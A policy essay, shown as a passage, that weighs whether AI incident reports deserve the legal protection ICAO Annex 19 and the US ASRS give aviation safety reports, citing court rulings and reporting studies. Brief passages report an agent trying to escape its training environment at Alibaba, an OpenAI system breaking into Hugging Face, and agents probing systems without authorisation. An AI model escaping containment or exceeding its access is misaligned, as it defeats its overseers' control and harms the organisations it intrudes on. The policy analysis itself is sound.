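# ICAO's protection of aviation safety reports, applied to AI incident reports

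## What Annex 19 protects and when the protection gives way

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets international standards for civil aviation. It has 193 member states and works under the Chicago Convention of 1944, whose numbered annexes contain the technical rules. Annex 19 covers safety management, including the protection of safety reports. Airlines and regulators learn of many hazards only because a pilot, a mechanic or an air traffic controller chooses to report a mistake, often one that led only to a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. People who expect their report to turn up in a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or a newspaper may decide not to file it. Annex 19 therefore obliges states to limit what anyone may do with such reports, with some exceptions. Governments that now want reports of AI incidents,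 events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, have to decide whether to protect those reports in a similar way, and the aviation rules are an obvious model.

### How far the rules bind

An annex contains standards, which use the word "shall", and recommended practices, which use "should". States undertake to conform to standards, and Article 38 of the convention requires a state that does not conform to notify ICAO of the difference. States undertake only to try to conform to recommended practices, and Article 38 does not require them to notify ICAO if they don't. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent states the current text, describes standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A government can therefore depart from the protection rules by notifying ICAO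 that it does so. ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly complained that these notifications arrive late or out of date, so the absence of a notified difference is weak evidence that a state applies the rules.

The protection began as guidance, first in Attachment E to Annex 13, the annex on accident investigation, and then in Attachment B to Annex 19, which the ICAO Council adopted in February 2013. Amendment 1, adopted in March 2016 and applicable from November 2019, turned that guidance into standards and recommended practices in a new Appendix 3. An appendix has the same force as the rules it belongs to. The Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025, and it has applied since 26 November 2026. It moved the protection provisions from section 5.3 to section 5.4 and reworded some definitions, but changed little of the protection's substance.

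The official explanation of these rules is still incomplete. Part I of ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) covers accident investigation records. ICAO planned to publish Part II, on the reports that Annex 19 covers, in the last quarter of 2026. ICAO's *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) does not list Part II among the new publications for August, and whether it has appeared since is unconfirmed. Otherwise, the fullest guidance is a chapter in the fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018). That edition predates Amendment 2, but most of its explanations still apply because the protective text changed so little.

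### Which reports, and whose

Annex 19 protects "safety data" and "safety information". Safety data are facts collected to maintain or improve safety, for instance through incident reports, inspections or flight monitoring. Safety information is safety data that has been processed into a usable form, such as an analysis of which runways have the most aborted landings. The "source" is the individual or organisation that provides either one, so both the crews who report incidents and an airline that passes their reports to the regulator can be sources.

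Section 5.4 makes protection a standard for voluntary reports but only a recommendation for mandatory ones. The usual justification is that people need an incentive to volunteer information, and need it less where the law compels them to report. But ICAO also explains that some states protect both kinds equally, because they think a legal duty may not be enough to bring in the relevant facts and that reporters who feel safe supply details they would otherwise leave out. The second view looks stronger for the details that matter most to prevention, since it is much harder to compel a frank account of why a pilot misread the display than a report that the aircraft left its assigned altitude.

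It is unclear whether Annex 19 protects people who are named in a report but did not make it. According to the manual, it does not, although a state may choose to protect them. On that reading, Annex 19 would protect a first officer who reports a captain's error, but not necessarily the captain. However, Appendix 3 bars the use of reports in proceedings against "employees, operational personnel or organizations", and does not limit this to those who made the report. The manual and the appendix are hard to reconcile, and a national law that copies the appendix without resolving the conflict will leave the courts to decide who is protected.

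States may always use a report to take preventive, corrective or remedial action that safety requires, without needing an exception. ICAO gives the example of an air traffic controller who briefly loses consciousness at work. No aircraft come too close to each other, and the controller's own report is the only evidence that anything happened. The employer may take the controller off duty and order a medical examination, which may lead to treatment or retirement, but the controller should suffer no financial or reputational loss in the process. If the employer simply dismissed the controller, colleagues would very likely stop making similar reports.

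Corrective action can include suspending or revoking a licence, which the licence holder may well experience as punishment. ICAO distinguishes corrective from punitive action by the objective and effect of the measure. A regulator may use a report to support action if it can show a clear link between that action and safety. It may not use the report for purely punitive action unless an exception applies. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a good deal of trust from pilots, who could lose their livelihood whether the action is corrective or punitive.

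The scheme is based on what people in aviation call just culture, the practice of not punishing honest errors while still punishing gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Annex 19 does not use the term, but it describes a workplace where staff can trust that they will not be punished for acts or omissions "commensurate with their training and experience". The test in the manual is whether one could reasonably expect another person with the same training and experience to do the same thing. An airline's safety policy must also make clear which behaviour is unacceptable and when staff will not be disciplined.

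### Appendix 3, from the balance to the custodian

Appendix 3 begins by requiring national law to balance the protection of reports against the proper administration of justice and to specify the conditions under which a report qualifies for protection. States have latitude in drafting these laws because their legal systems differ. ICAO's examples include the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 and Part 193 of the US federal aviation regulations.

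Three barred uses follow:

- disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organisations;
- disclosure to the public;
- any other purpose than maintaining or improving safety.

The last covers the other two. Rules of this kind are use restrictions, meaning they limit what a report may be used for. They differ from anti-retaliation protection, which forbids an employer from punishing someone for reporting but still lets any court obtain the report on request.

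Only a "competent authority", the court or other body that a state designates, can lift the protection. The authority can vary with the request. ICAO suggests a court when a litigant wants a report, a government department when a member of the public asks for one, and the civil aviation authority when a regulator wants to act on one. Inside a company, it might be the safety manager or a panel that includes an employee representative. The manual recommends assigning these roles permanently, so that everyone knows in advance who will decide and by what procedure. Section 5.4 likewise recommends that safety agencies and the justice system make their arrangements before a case arises.

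The authority can lift protection on three grounds, which Annex 19 calls principles of exception. One applies when facts and circumstances reasonably indicate that conduct amounting to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity under national law may have caused the event. Gross negligence generally means serious disregard of an obvious risk. Wilful misconduct means doing something while knowing that it is wrong or not caring whether it is.

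The misconduct exception has no balancing test, so the authority can release a report without finding that release is necessary or considering how it would affect future reporting. The threshold is also fairly low. ICAO explains that the facts need only give a reasonable basis for thinking that misconduct may have occurred. Often only the report's contents can show how bad the conduct was, so requiring proof before opening the report would be circular. The exception is also arguably fair, because just culture never promised to protect reckless or criminal conduct.

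The weak point of the protection is its reliance on national law. On its face, Appendix 3 would allow a state whose criminal code punishes ordinary carelessness that endangers an aircraft to open a large share of honest error reports as evidence of "criminal activity". A state could also be stricter about granting exceptions, because Appendix 3 sets out when an authority *may* grant one but never requires it to. For example, a national law could add a balancing test for misconduct cases and still comply with Annex 19.

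The other two exceptions are much harder to meet. One covers release for the proper administration of justice, and the other covers release for maintaining or improving safety. For either, the authority must first review the material, then find that release is necessary and that its benefits outweigh the likely "adverse domestic and international impact" on the future collection and availability of safety data. The test includes international impact because states agree on how safety information will be protected before they exchange it, so a disclosure in one country can make others more reluctant to share. The authority also considers whether the source consents.

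Regulators can use reports for corrective action without any exception, so the safety exception presumably matters when someone wants to release a report more widely, for example to warn the public. ICAO publishes examples of national laws, but its repository for decisions by competent authorities has no entries, so it is hard to learn from ICAO how authorities weigh these matters in practice.

A report keeps some protection even after an authority grants an exception. When the material is used in legal proceedings, Appendix 3 requires "authoritative safeguards", such as a protective order that forbids further publication, a closed hearing, private inspection by the judge or the removal of names. Removing names does not always conceal who was involved. If only one airline in a country flies a certain type of aircraft, naming the type identifies the airline and perhaps the crew. Any public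 disclosure must either comply with privacy law or take a de-identified, summarised or aggregate form.

States with freedom-of-information laws must exempt safety data that people supplied voluntarily. Otherwise, anyone could use those laws to obtain from the regulator what a court might refuse to release. States must also ensure that their system for collecting safety data has a custodian, a person or organisation responsible for applying all these protections. A final provision extends the same principles to workplace recordings, such as those from cockpit voice recorders, which capture people who did not choose to report anything.

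### A wrongly set altitude

A hypothetical case shows how the tests work together. A controller clears an airliner to descend to 9,000 feet. The captain dials in 8,000, and the aircraft levels off a thousand feet too low. The controller notices and orders a climb. During the climb, a passenger standing in the aisle falls and sprains her wrist. No other aircraft is nearby, and the state opens no accident investigation. The next day the captain files a voluntary report, writing that he had been up since 4 a.m. and set the altitude while answering a question from the cabin crew. The airline passes the report to the regulator. Months later, the passenger sues the airline and asks the court for the report.

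By then the airline may already have sent the captain for extra simulator training and kept him off the roster until he finished it. The regulator may have told the airline to change how its pilots cross-check altitude settings. Both are corrective actions and need no exception, but using the captain's own report to fine him simply as punishment would need one.

The passenger's request falls under the bar on using reports in civil proceedings against an organisation, and the court is the competent authority. In such cases, ICAO advises states to have at least a presumption against using the report, which she can try to rebut. She would have to specify the information she wants and show that it is relevant and that she cannot get it or something similar elsewhere. The court might also ask how her case would suffer without it.

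The misconduct exception probably does not help her. Dialling a wrong number while distracted is a slip that other pilots with the same training could make, and tiredness alone does not make it gross negligence. If there were evidence that the captain knew he was over his legal duty hours and flew anyway, the court could find a reasonable basis for suspecting wilful misconduct and release the report without considering the effect on other pilots.

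The remaining exception is for the administration of justice. Radar data and the recorded radio exchange already establish that the aircraft was at 8,000 feet when it should have been at 9,000. The report adds only the captain's explanation, which he can give as a witness. Release is therefore probably unnecessary, in which case the request fails without the court having to weigh the benefits and harms of release. If the captain had died or could no longer remember the flight, the report might be the only source for his explanation. The court would then have to weigh its value to the passenger against the chance that other pilots would hear of the ruling and stop writing such frank reports. For a sprained wrist, it seems fairly clear that the report should stay protected. For a permanent disability this would be less clear, and a court might release the relevant passage under a protective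 order.

The safety exception doesn't help her either, because she wants compensation. If she filed a freedom-of-information request with the regulator, the exemption for voluntary reports should block it.

### Why accident investigations have their own regime

If the passenger had broken her wrist, different rules would have applied. ICAO counts most fractures as serious injuries, and a serious injury to someone on board makes the event an accident, which Annex 13 covers. Once a state has opened an investigation under Annex 13, that annex, rather than Annex 19, protects the investigation records it lists, such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements to investigators. It continues to protect them after the investigators publish their final report.

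ICAO drew this boundary to avoid overlap. Without it, the same recording could be subject to two sets of tests, and litigants would argue for the weaker one. The two regimes also gather material differently. Annex 19 is mainly meant to maintain a flow of reports that people could withhold. Accident investigations are normally conducted by a specialised, independent authority, which gathers evidence about one event from everyone involved, willing or not. ICAO describes the authority's "sole purpose" as accident and incident prevention. In March 2026 the Council approved changes to Annex 13, applicable from November 2028, to make clear that these investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The captain's voluntary report would move to the Annex 13 regime only if it became one of the records that Annex 13 lists, not merely because an investigation had begun.

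## The case for protecting AI incident reports from other uses

Annex 19 protects voluntary reports because people can withhold them. The same reasoning applied to AI starts from near misses, which are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Outsiders rarely see them, so a regulator or rival company learns of one only if an insider reports it. Insiders tend to keep quiet when a court, regulator or employer could use their report against them, and then nobody outside the company learns from the near miss. If this reasoning is right, restricting how reports can be used brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. Courts lose little, because without the restriction there would have been no report.

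Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that AI developers and deployers should have incentives to share near misses, with aviation's "voluntary, confidential, and non-punitive approach" as a guide. In a 2026 article on incident reporting under the EU's AI Act, Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposed separating reporting from liability and creating independent bodies to investigate AI incidents, according to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026). Ansari adds that when the same institutions operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

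*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) is about attacks on AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It cites European aviation law as proof that a state can require reports without punishing the people who make them. The paper draws on 23 experts, but it says authorship doesn't imply agreement with every part, so they may not all endorse the aviation model.

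### Who knows about a near miss

Decent evidence from other industries supports the claim that near misses outnumber accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another healthcare estimate that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. It is unknown whether AI has a similar ratio.

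Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the press, which mainly covers events that have already hurt someone. Shrishak criticizes existing incident catalogues for this reliance on the press, and a supporter of a federal database quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* says the US government usually learns of AI failures the same way. Volunteers and civil society groups do much of the work of filling the public databases. Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information engineers would need to prevent similar incidents.

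A reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an August 2026 essay on AI incident reporting, describes a case that shows how little outsiders may see. A cloud firewall caught an agent trying to get out of its environment while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. The training team took this for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps against the training records. They mentioned it in a long research paper, and the press didn't notice for months. If they had left it out, probably nobody else would have known.

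Other AI failures are easier to see from outside. A user sees a chatbot's dangerous advice before the developer does, and independent testers find flaws the company missed. According to the same reader, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed it. The case for protection is therefore strongest for what happens inside a company, during training, testing and internal use, and much weaker for harm that the victims can report themselves.

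### Why insiders keep quiet

Wei and Heim conclude from earlier research that fear of identification, reprisal and damage to reputation is a primary reason people don't report incidents. The fear persists even in anonymous systems, and a lack of confidentiality can affect both how many incidents people report and which kinds. When the law requires a hospital to pass on reports with names attached, staff become more reluctant to use the hospital's internal system. A badly designed duty to report AI incidents could likewise leave a company with less candid internal records than it had before.

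*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) compares interviews with 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report incidents because they feared blame and stigma, and only two of them worked somewhere that encouraged reporting. If nobody fell ill, the incident usually went unreported. The aviation workers' employers strongly encouraged reports and used them in training.

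Twenty interviews can show that this fear exists and how people describe it, but not how much of the difference comes from legal protection, because aviation workers also have different training, different managers and a legal duty to report some events. A use restriction would also address only some of the laboratory workers' fears, because it can keep a report out of court but can't stop colleagues from thinking less of the person who spilled the sample.

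The protection that AI incident reports need also depends on whether the employee or the company is reluctant to report. An engineer who tells a manager about a failed safeguard mostly risks their career, so anti-retaliation protection may help more than a bar on using the report in lawsuits. A company risks litigation, regulatory action and the loss of trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues attribute under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention to worries about intellectual property. They also warn that if the law requires detailed reports of security incidents, someone could attack an AI system purely so that the resulting report exposes its owner's secrets. Aviation hardly has to consider this threat, and keeping reports out of court would not remove it. The full evidence would have to stay confidential, with only a limited part included in any published account.

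### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Most people who recommend an aviation model for AI are thinking of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It began in 1975 and takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, chose the space agency NASA to run it. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't fine a pilot or take away a licence. Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in the system to this separation and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

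Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID essay, describes filing a report after briefly entering a corner of the restricted airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". No harm resulted, but the same kind of overlap could mislead another pilot with worse results.

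Reporters give NASA their name and contact details so that an analyst can ask them questions. Once NASA has what it needs, it returns the identifying part of the form, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. From then on, the report is anonymous rather than just confidential. NASA adds the de-identified report to a database that anyone can search, and publishes lessons in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

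Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. US aviation regulations forbid the FAA to use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement action. The exceptions are information about accidents and criminal offences, which the programme excludes altogether. The FAA may still learn of the same event from radar or a controller, and may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule. But its published policy is to impose no fine and no licence suspension if the following conditions hold:

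- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action over the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

Appendix 3 of Annex 19 does not require relief of this second kind. It restricts what others may do with a report, whereas the FAA also rewards the person for filing one. The US rule is narrower in another respect, since it binds the FAA but does not cover private lawsuits. Much of the practical protection against a private litigant comes from NASA no longer knowing who wrote the report.

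Wei and Heim write that the system had received more than two million reports by 2023 and that it has produced information unavailable from other sources. It is less clear how well the design would transfer to AI.

Keeping reporters anonymous is one difficulty. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft in similar airspace, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a few technical details could identify the company and perhaps the team. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports should avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to each contain many reports. This would protect reporters better, but it would also remove the kind of detail that made Accascina's report worth reading, and such broad categories might hide the unusual failures that engineers most need to hear about.

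Relief from penalties may also motivate AI companies less than it motivates pilots. The reader who described the Alibaba case points out that air traffic controllers can see what an aircraft does without waiting for a report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has good reason to think that the FAA already knows, so relief from a penalty is valuable. An AI company whose agent misbehaves on its own servers may reasonably expect nobody to find out, so a promise to waive the penalty gives it little reason to report. This suggests that protection would work better if governments could also discover incidents independently, for example through inspections.

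### An industry version without the legal protection

The US has no AI equivalent of ASRS, though the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub partly inspired by it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces an industry draft for a similar system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into guidance. Contributors from companies including Cisco, NVIDIA and Hugging Face wrote the draft, and the proposal cites ASRS as a precedent.

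According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report an AI system that gets into another organisation's systems without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. A company might well worry about admitting to such serious events.

A private exchange can promise that its members will keep a report confidential, but it can't stop a court from ordering a member to hand the report over or a regulator from acting on it. The Linux Foundation says the exchange would respect existing legal and regulatory obligations. Accascina also objects that no public institution would fill NASA's role, since governments would participate only as "non-controlling observers". The essay's suggested default is to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public,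 with narrow, time-limited exceptions. That seems right, because the case for protection depends on other people learning from the reports, and if only members see the lessons, everyone else can repeat the mistakes.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim distinguish between incident reporting for safety learning, which helps others prevent a repeat, and reporting for accountability, which makes someone answer for the harm. They find that systems serving both purposes are rare, because the two often call for opposite designs. Few companies will voluntarily send reports to an agency that can fine them for the contents. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a protected channel for sharing information and a public complaints channel that can lead to audits.

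The case for protection applies to some AI incident reports, but not all. Wei and Heim say it is unclear whether the FAA's voluntary programmes are an appropriate model for AI, and they do not advocate copying aviation. They report a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since no harm occurred. In the industries they studied, reporting is usually mandatory for events that killed or injured someone.

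Regulation 376/2014 (EU, 2014) might look like an exception to their finding because it requires aviation professionals to report events that pose a significant risk to safety. Its preamble says that voluntary systems should complement the mandatory ones. Both kinds of report are covered by just culture protections and have names removed. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could support the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act.

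Regulation 376/2014 requires people to report incidents but limits how their reports can be used, so it is still largely a system for learning rather than for holding people accountable for what they report. It shows that reports can be protected even when they are mandatory. This may be the more useful precedent for AI, since a company that expects no one to discover an incident has little reason to report it voluntarily, and a duty to report at least gives the company something to lose by staying silent.

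### Whether more reports mean more safety

Regulation 376/2014 combines reporting duties with protections, so if reports rise under it, either could be the cause. Even if protection clearly caused the rise, that would not show whether flying had become safer. Near misses in the ASRS database more than doubled in a decade, but The New York Times could not tell whether safety had worsened or people had reported more, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*. Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something happens, because people's willingness to report also changes.

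A better measure of a reporting system is the share of real events that reach it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA's systems. Such estimates are rare, and this one is weak evidence about the effect of protecting reports, because pilots have no particular reason to hide a wildlife collision. Nobody outside the AI companies could estimate the total number of AI near misses.

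The clearest evidence in Wei and Heim's review that reporting reduced harm comes from a system built for accountability. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Fear of consequences may have made the companies more careful. So exposing companies to consequences can also improve safety, and a restriction on how reports can be used that weakened this pressure would lose some of that benefit, even if it brought in more reports.

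Protected reports can still be useful. A single report of a confusing radio phrase can be enough for a regulator to change the phrase. But the evidence that protection encourages people to report is stronger than the evidence on how much it improves safety. Any improvement depends on somebody analysing the reports and acting on them, and Wei and Heim judge that AI does not yet have a mature process for either.

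### Why most railways stayed out

The best test of whether ASRS can be copied comes from US railways. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System on ASRS and also had NASA run it. Wei and Heim cite 2022 figures showing that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective.

The count may exaggerate the failure, because a company with a few miles of track counts as much as a national operator. It also measures the choices of employers rather than workers. A pilot can report to ASRS whether or not the airline approves, whereas the railway programme depended on companies choosing to join. The low turnout is therefore compatible with employees reporting more when they feel protected, but it is strong evidence against expecting companies to join a protected scheme just because it exists.

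AI companies may be even harder to recruit. Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. They also note that harms from general-purpose AI cross many industries, so no single group of companies holds all the relevant facts. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes run in partnership with trade unions, which can vouch for a scheme to their members and complain if management breaks the terms, but unions barely exist in the AI industry. Close collaboration between regulators and AI companies could also raise worries about industry capture.

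A government could avoid the railways' problem of getting companies to join by protecting every report of a defined kind by law, as Annex 19 asks states to do. Employees would then be protected without waiting for their company to join. Companies still would not have to share what they know. Getting them to do so for serious incidents would probably require a legal duty to report, with protection for the people who supply the details.

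## The case for keeping AI incident reports open to courts and the public

Few people would object to protecting an engineer who reports her own mistake. Annex 19 also protects organisations, by counting them as sources and barring the use of reports in proceedings against them. If a government copied this rule for AI, a developer could report a failure to a regulator and then withhold the report from the people the failure hurt.

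Suppose an AI agent managing a hospital's appointments cancels several hundred scans, and some patients learn months late that they have cancer. Six months earlier, the developer's engineers had watched the same agent delete bookings in a test, and the company had reported this to a protected reporting scheme as a near miss. The patients can use hospital records to show that the scans never took place. To win damages from the developer, they would probably also have to show that it knew, or should have known, about the fault. The near-miss report would be the best, and perhaps the only, proof of that.

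The misconduct exception in Appendix 3 requires some reason to suspect at least gross negligence, and the patients may have none until they read the report. The exception for the administration of justice suits them better, since they may be unable to make their case without the report. But the authority could still refuse if it thought release would harm future reporting more than it would help the patients.

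Supporters of protection accept limits. The *Information Protection Toolkit* (2017), guidance from the independent Flight Safety Foundation, would shield individuals and organisations from legal and disciplinary proceedings except in cases of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. In *Safety Information Protection*, a column for the foundation's magazine, Quinn (2013) wrote that "no responsible observer" wants the industry to be immune from ordinary criminal law.

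This concession concerns punishment for bad conduct, but most people injured by a product want compensation, which the law often grants for carelessness well short of gross negligence. Quinn, who was vice-chair of an ICAO task force on these rules, also complained that exceptions for the "proper administration of justice" were too vague and subjective. The patients would depend most on that kind of exception.

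### What aviation has besides protection

Passengers can tolerate some secrecy about airlines' safety reports because other institutions check the airlines. Airlines and their pilots need licences and must by law report accidents, and an independent agency investigates serious crashes and publishes its findings. AI developers generally need no licence. Laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to require reports of some serious incidents, but AI has no established equivalent of aviation's accident investigators.

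Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on news reports. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and since then only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. The editors may have missed some responses, and the database is not a representative sample. Still, companies evidently do not always explain an incident, even when they are known to be responsible for it.

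The first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash is an exception in the same study. Because it was a transport accident, official investigators published detailed reports, and a researcher later identified 24 distinct sources of risk from the public record. Few AI failures leave such a record. If a government protected companies' reports before creating similar investigators, it could remove one source of evidence without providing another.

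Wei and Heim list several ways AI differs from aviation, including few unions, strong competition and harms spread across many sectors. These differences affect accountability as well as recruitment to a voluntary scheme. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee from the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union reviews the reports, so someone besides the company and its regulator knows what the company knew. An AI scheme would usually have no union to take part in the review. Competition gives developers a commercial reason to hide failures from customers and rivals, and they could use a safety protection to do so. If an AI model serves hospitals, banks and schools, a confidential report to one regulator may never reach the regulators of the other sectors.

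Wei and Heim also raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare what the regulator knew with what it did. Sending the reports to an agency that doesn't regulate the industry, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System does with NASA, reduces this risk. But such an agency can't penalise companies, so another body still has to impose any penalties.

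### Reporting data breaches to an enforcer

The best evidence that accountability reduces harm is still Kesari's study of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general, who enforce state law. According to Wei and Heim, the study found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws. It also looked at states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, where companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, data-breach complaints fell by 13.1%.

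Deterrence may explain these results, or consumers may have heard about breaches sooner and protected themselves. Either explanation counts against a secret reporting scheme for AI incidents, because deterrence depends on an enforcer being able to act on the report, and people need to hear about a breach to protect themselves.

The study makes it plausible that requiring companies to report AI incidents to an enforcer can reduce harm. The encryption loophole also suggests that companies will use any gap in the definition of a reportable incident. But the study didn't compare reports that courts could use with reports that they couldn't, so it doesn't show how much harm a use restriction would do. Data breaches are also easier to define than AI incidents, and identity theft produces complaints that researchers can count, so the study isn't a sound basis for expecting a similar law to reduce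 AI harms by 10%.

### US courts and airlines' voluntary reports

Two US rulings, in the Cali and Lexington cases, concern voluntary reports under ASAP. American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The plaintiffs' lawyers sought documents including 23 from American's programme. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, Marcus (1997) refused to apply the privilege that some courts grant to a company's internal self-criticism, because American shared these reports with the FAA and the pilots' union. But he created a new privilege for them because he accepted that pilots would be less candid, and airlines less willing to document minor problems, if litigants could obtain the reports.

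The privilege was qualified, so a strong enough need could override it. The plaintiffs would have to explain in detail what they needed and show that they could not get it elsewhere. The judge would then read the documents in private and decide.

The plaintiffs objected that airlines could put every incident through the confidential programme, in which case victims "might never be able to prove notice of a hazard". Marcus called this concern legitimate but found it unpersuasive at that stage. He reasoned that regulators, controllers or the airlines presumably recorded serious errors elsewhere, and that nobody would record minor ones without the programme. He also conceded that reports from before the crash might reveal that American knew of hazards around Cali, and that the plaintiffs would struggle to prove they needed documents they hadn't seen.

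The Lexington case had the opposite outcome. In August 2006, Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from a runway in Lexington, Kentucky, that was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Forester (2008), in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006*, upheld an order that Comair give its ASAP reports to the plaintiffs. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that Congress had protected such reports only from release to the general public, and that the FAA's regulations allowed disclosure when a court ordered it. Giving the reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order was therefore lawful. The Cali ruling came before those regulations.

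According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Comair employees denied under oath that they knew of or remembered runway errors by the airline's pilots. If that was right, the reports may have been the best evidence of what Comair knew, much like the near-miss report in the hospital example.

Comair had warned that without a privilege ASAP would "wither and die". Southwest Airlines, the pilots' union and the FAA supported Comair, according to Claims Journal (2008). Forester replied that if the reports were meant to be off limits in lawsuits, Congress or the FAA should change the rules. Comair then said it would stay in ASAP, which Wei and Heim still described as a working programme in 2025.

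So one disclosure order did not destroy ASAP, though pilots may have written more guarded reports afterwards. The union's president knew of no earlier liability case that had used an ASAP report, so pilots might reasonably have thought the risk was still small. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, in which litigants obtain each other's documents. This is evidence for a chilling effect, but what people say in a survey is weaker evidence than what they do.

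Even with disclosure, the plaintiffs did not win every claim. Claims Journal (2011) reports that Forester later rejected one family's claim for punitive damages against Comair because the airline had trained its pilots properly and they had violated its procedures.

Companies' employees may need the reports too. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Canadian case in which lawyers for a dismissed flight attendant obtained confidential material from a programme similar to ASAP. A safety engineer who believed an AI company had sacked her for raising concerns might also need its incident reports, and a rule that protected the company could prevent her from using them.

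### Courts and cockpit recordings

Other rulings concern investigation records, which Annex 13 covers. Holland & Knight (2010) describes a US court that ordered the release of a raw cockpit recording to the parties in a crash lawsuit. The court said such a recording "is often the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case". The official investigation was already complete, and the court limited distribution of the audio to protect the crew's privacy.

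The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022) addresses the conflict between protecting safety records and disclosing them in court most fully. An Air Canada flight had an accident while landing in snow at Halifax in March 2015. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others. The Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the accident, held the only copy of the cockpit recording and refused to release it.

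Canadian law keeps cockpit voice recordings out of legal proceedings by default. Anyone who wants one has to show that it contains relevant and probative evidence they can't get elsewhere. A judge listens to it in private and weighs its importance for a fair trial against pilots' privacy and aviation safety. The Supreme Court of Canada warned against routine disclosure merely because recordings are reliable evidence, but voted seven to two to uphold a trial judge's decision to release one. The dissenting judges found legal errors in that decision and thought the Transportation Safety Board should have had a chance to argue its case in private. Only the litigants and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers could have the recording, as the Commercial Litigation Blog explains.

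Airbus asked for the recording as part of its defence. A restriction meant to protect the industry can therefore hurt a company within it. Similar disputes could easily arise over AI, since one company often builds a model and another deploys it. If each blamed the other for an accident, each would want the other's incident reports.

Cockpit recordings are a poor guide to how people would react to the disclosure of voluntary reports, because a recorder runs whether or not the crew feels candid, while a pilot can stop filing reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, one Canadian judge found no evidence that releasing recordings would make pilots talk less freely in the cockpit. Even if the judge was right, an engineer might not volunteer a written account of her own error if it could be disclosed.

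The Flight Safety Foundation endorsed a "qualified exception" from discovery for voluntary reports, similar to the protection that US law gives cockpit recordings. That is closer to the Cali ruling than to complete secrecy. People still disagree about how much need for a report a claimant must show, and how she can show it without having read the report.

None of these rulings gave the evidence to the general public. Wei and Heim point out that product manufacturers have also used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to keep defects secret. Opening AI incident reports to the public therefore requires publication rules as well as access for courts.

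### When only the developer has the logs

Supporters of protection reply that only the report is protected, so a claimant can still prove the underlying facts from other evidence. Marcus relied on a version of this argument in the Cali case. The argument works fairly well in aviation because radar, air traffic control recordings and wreckage are outside the airline's control.
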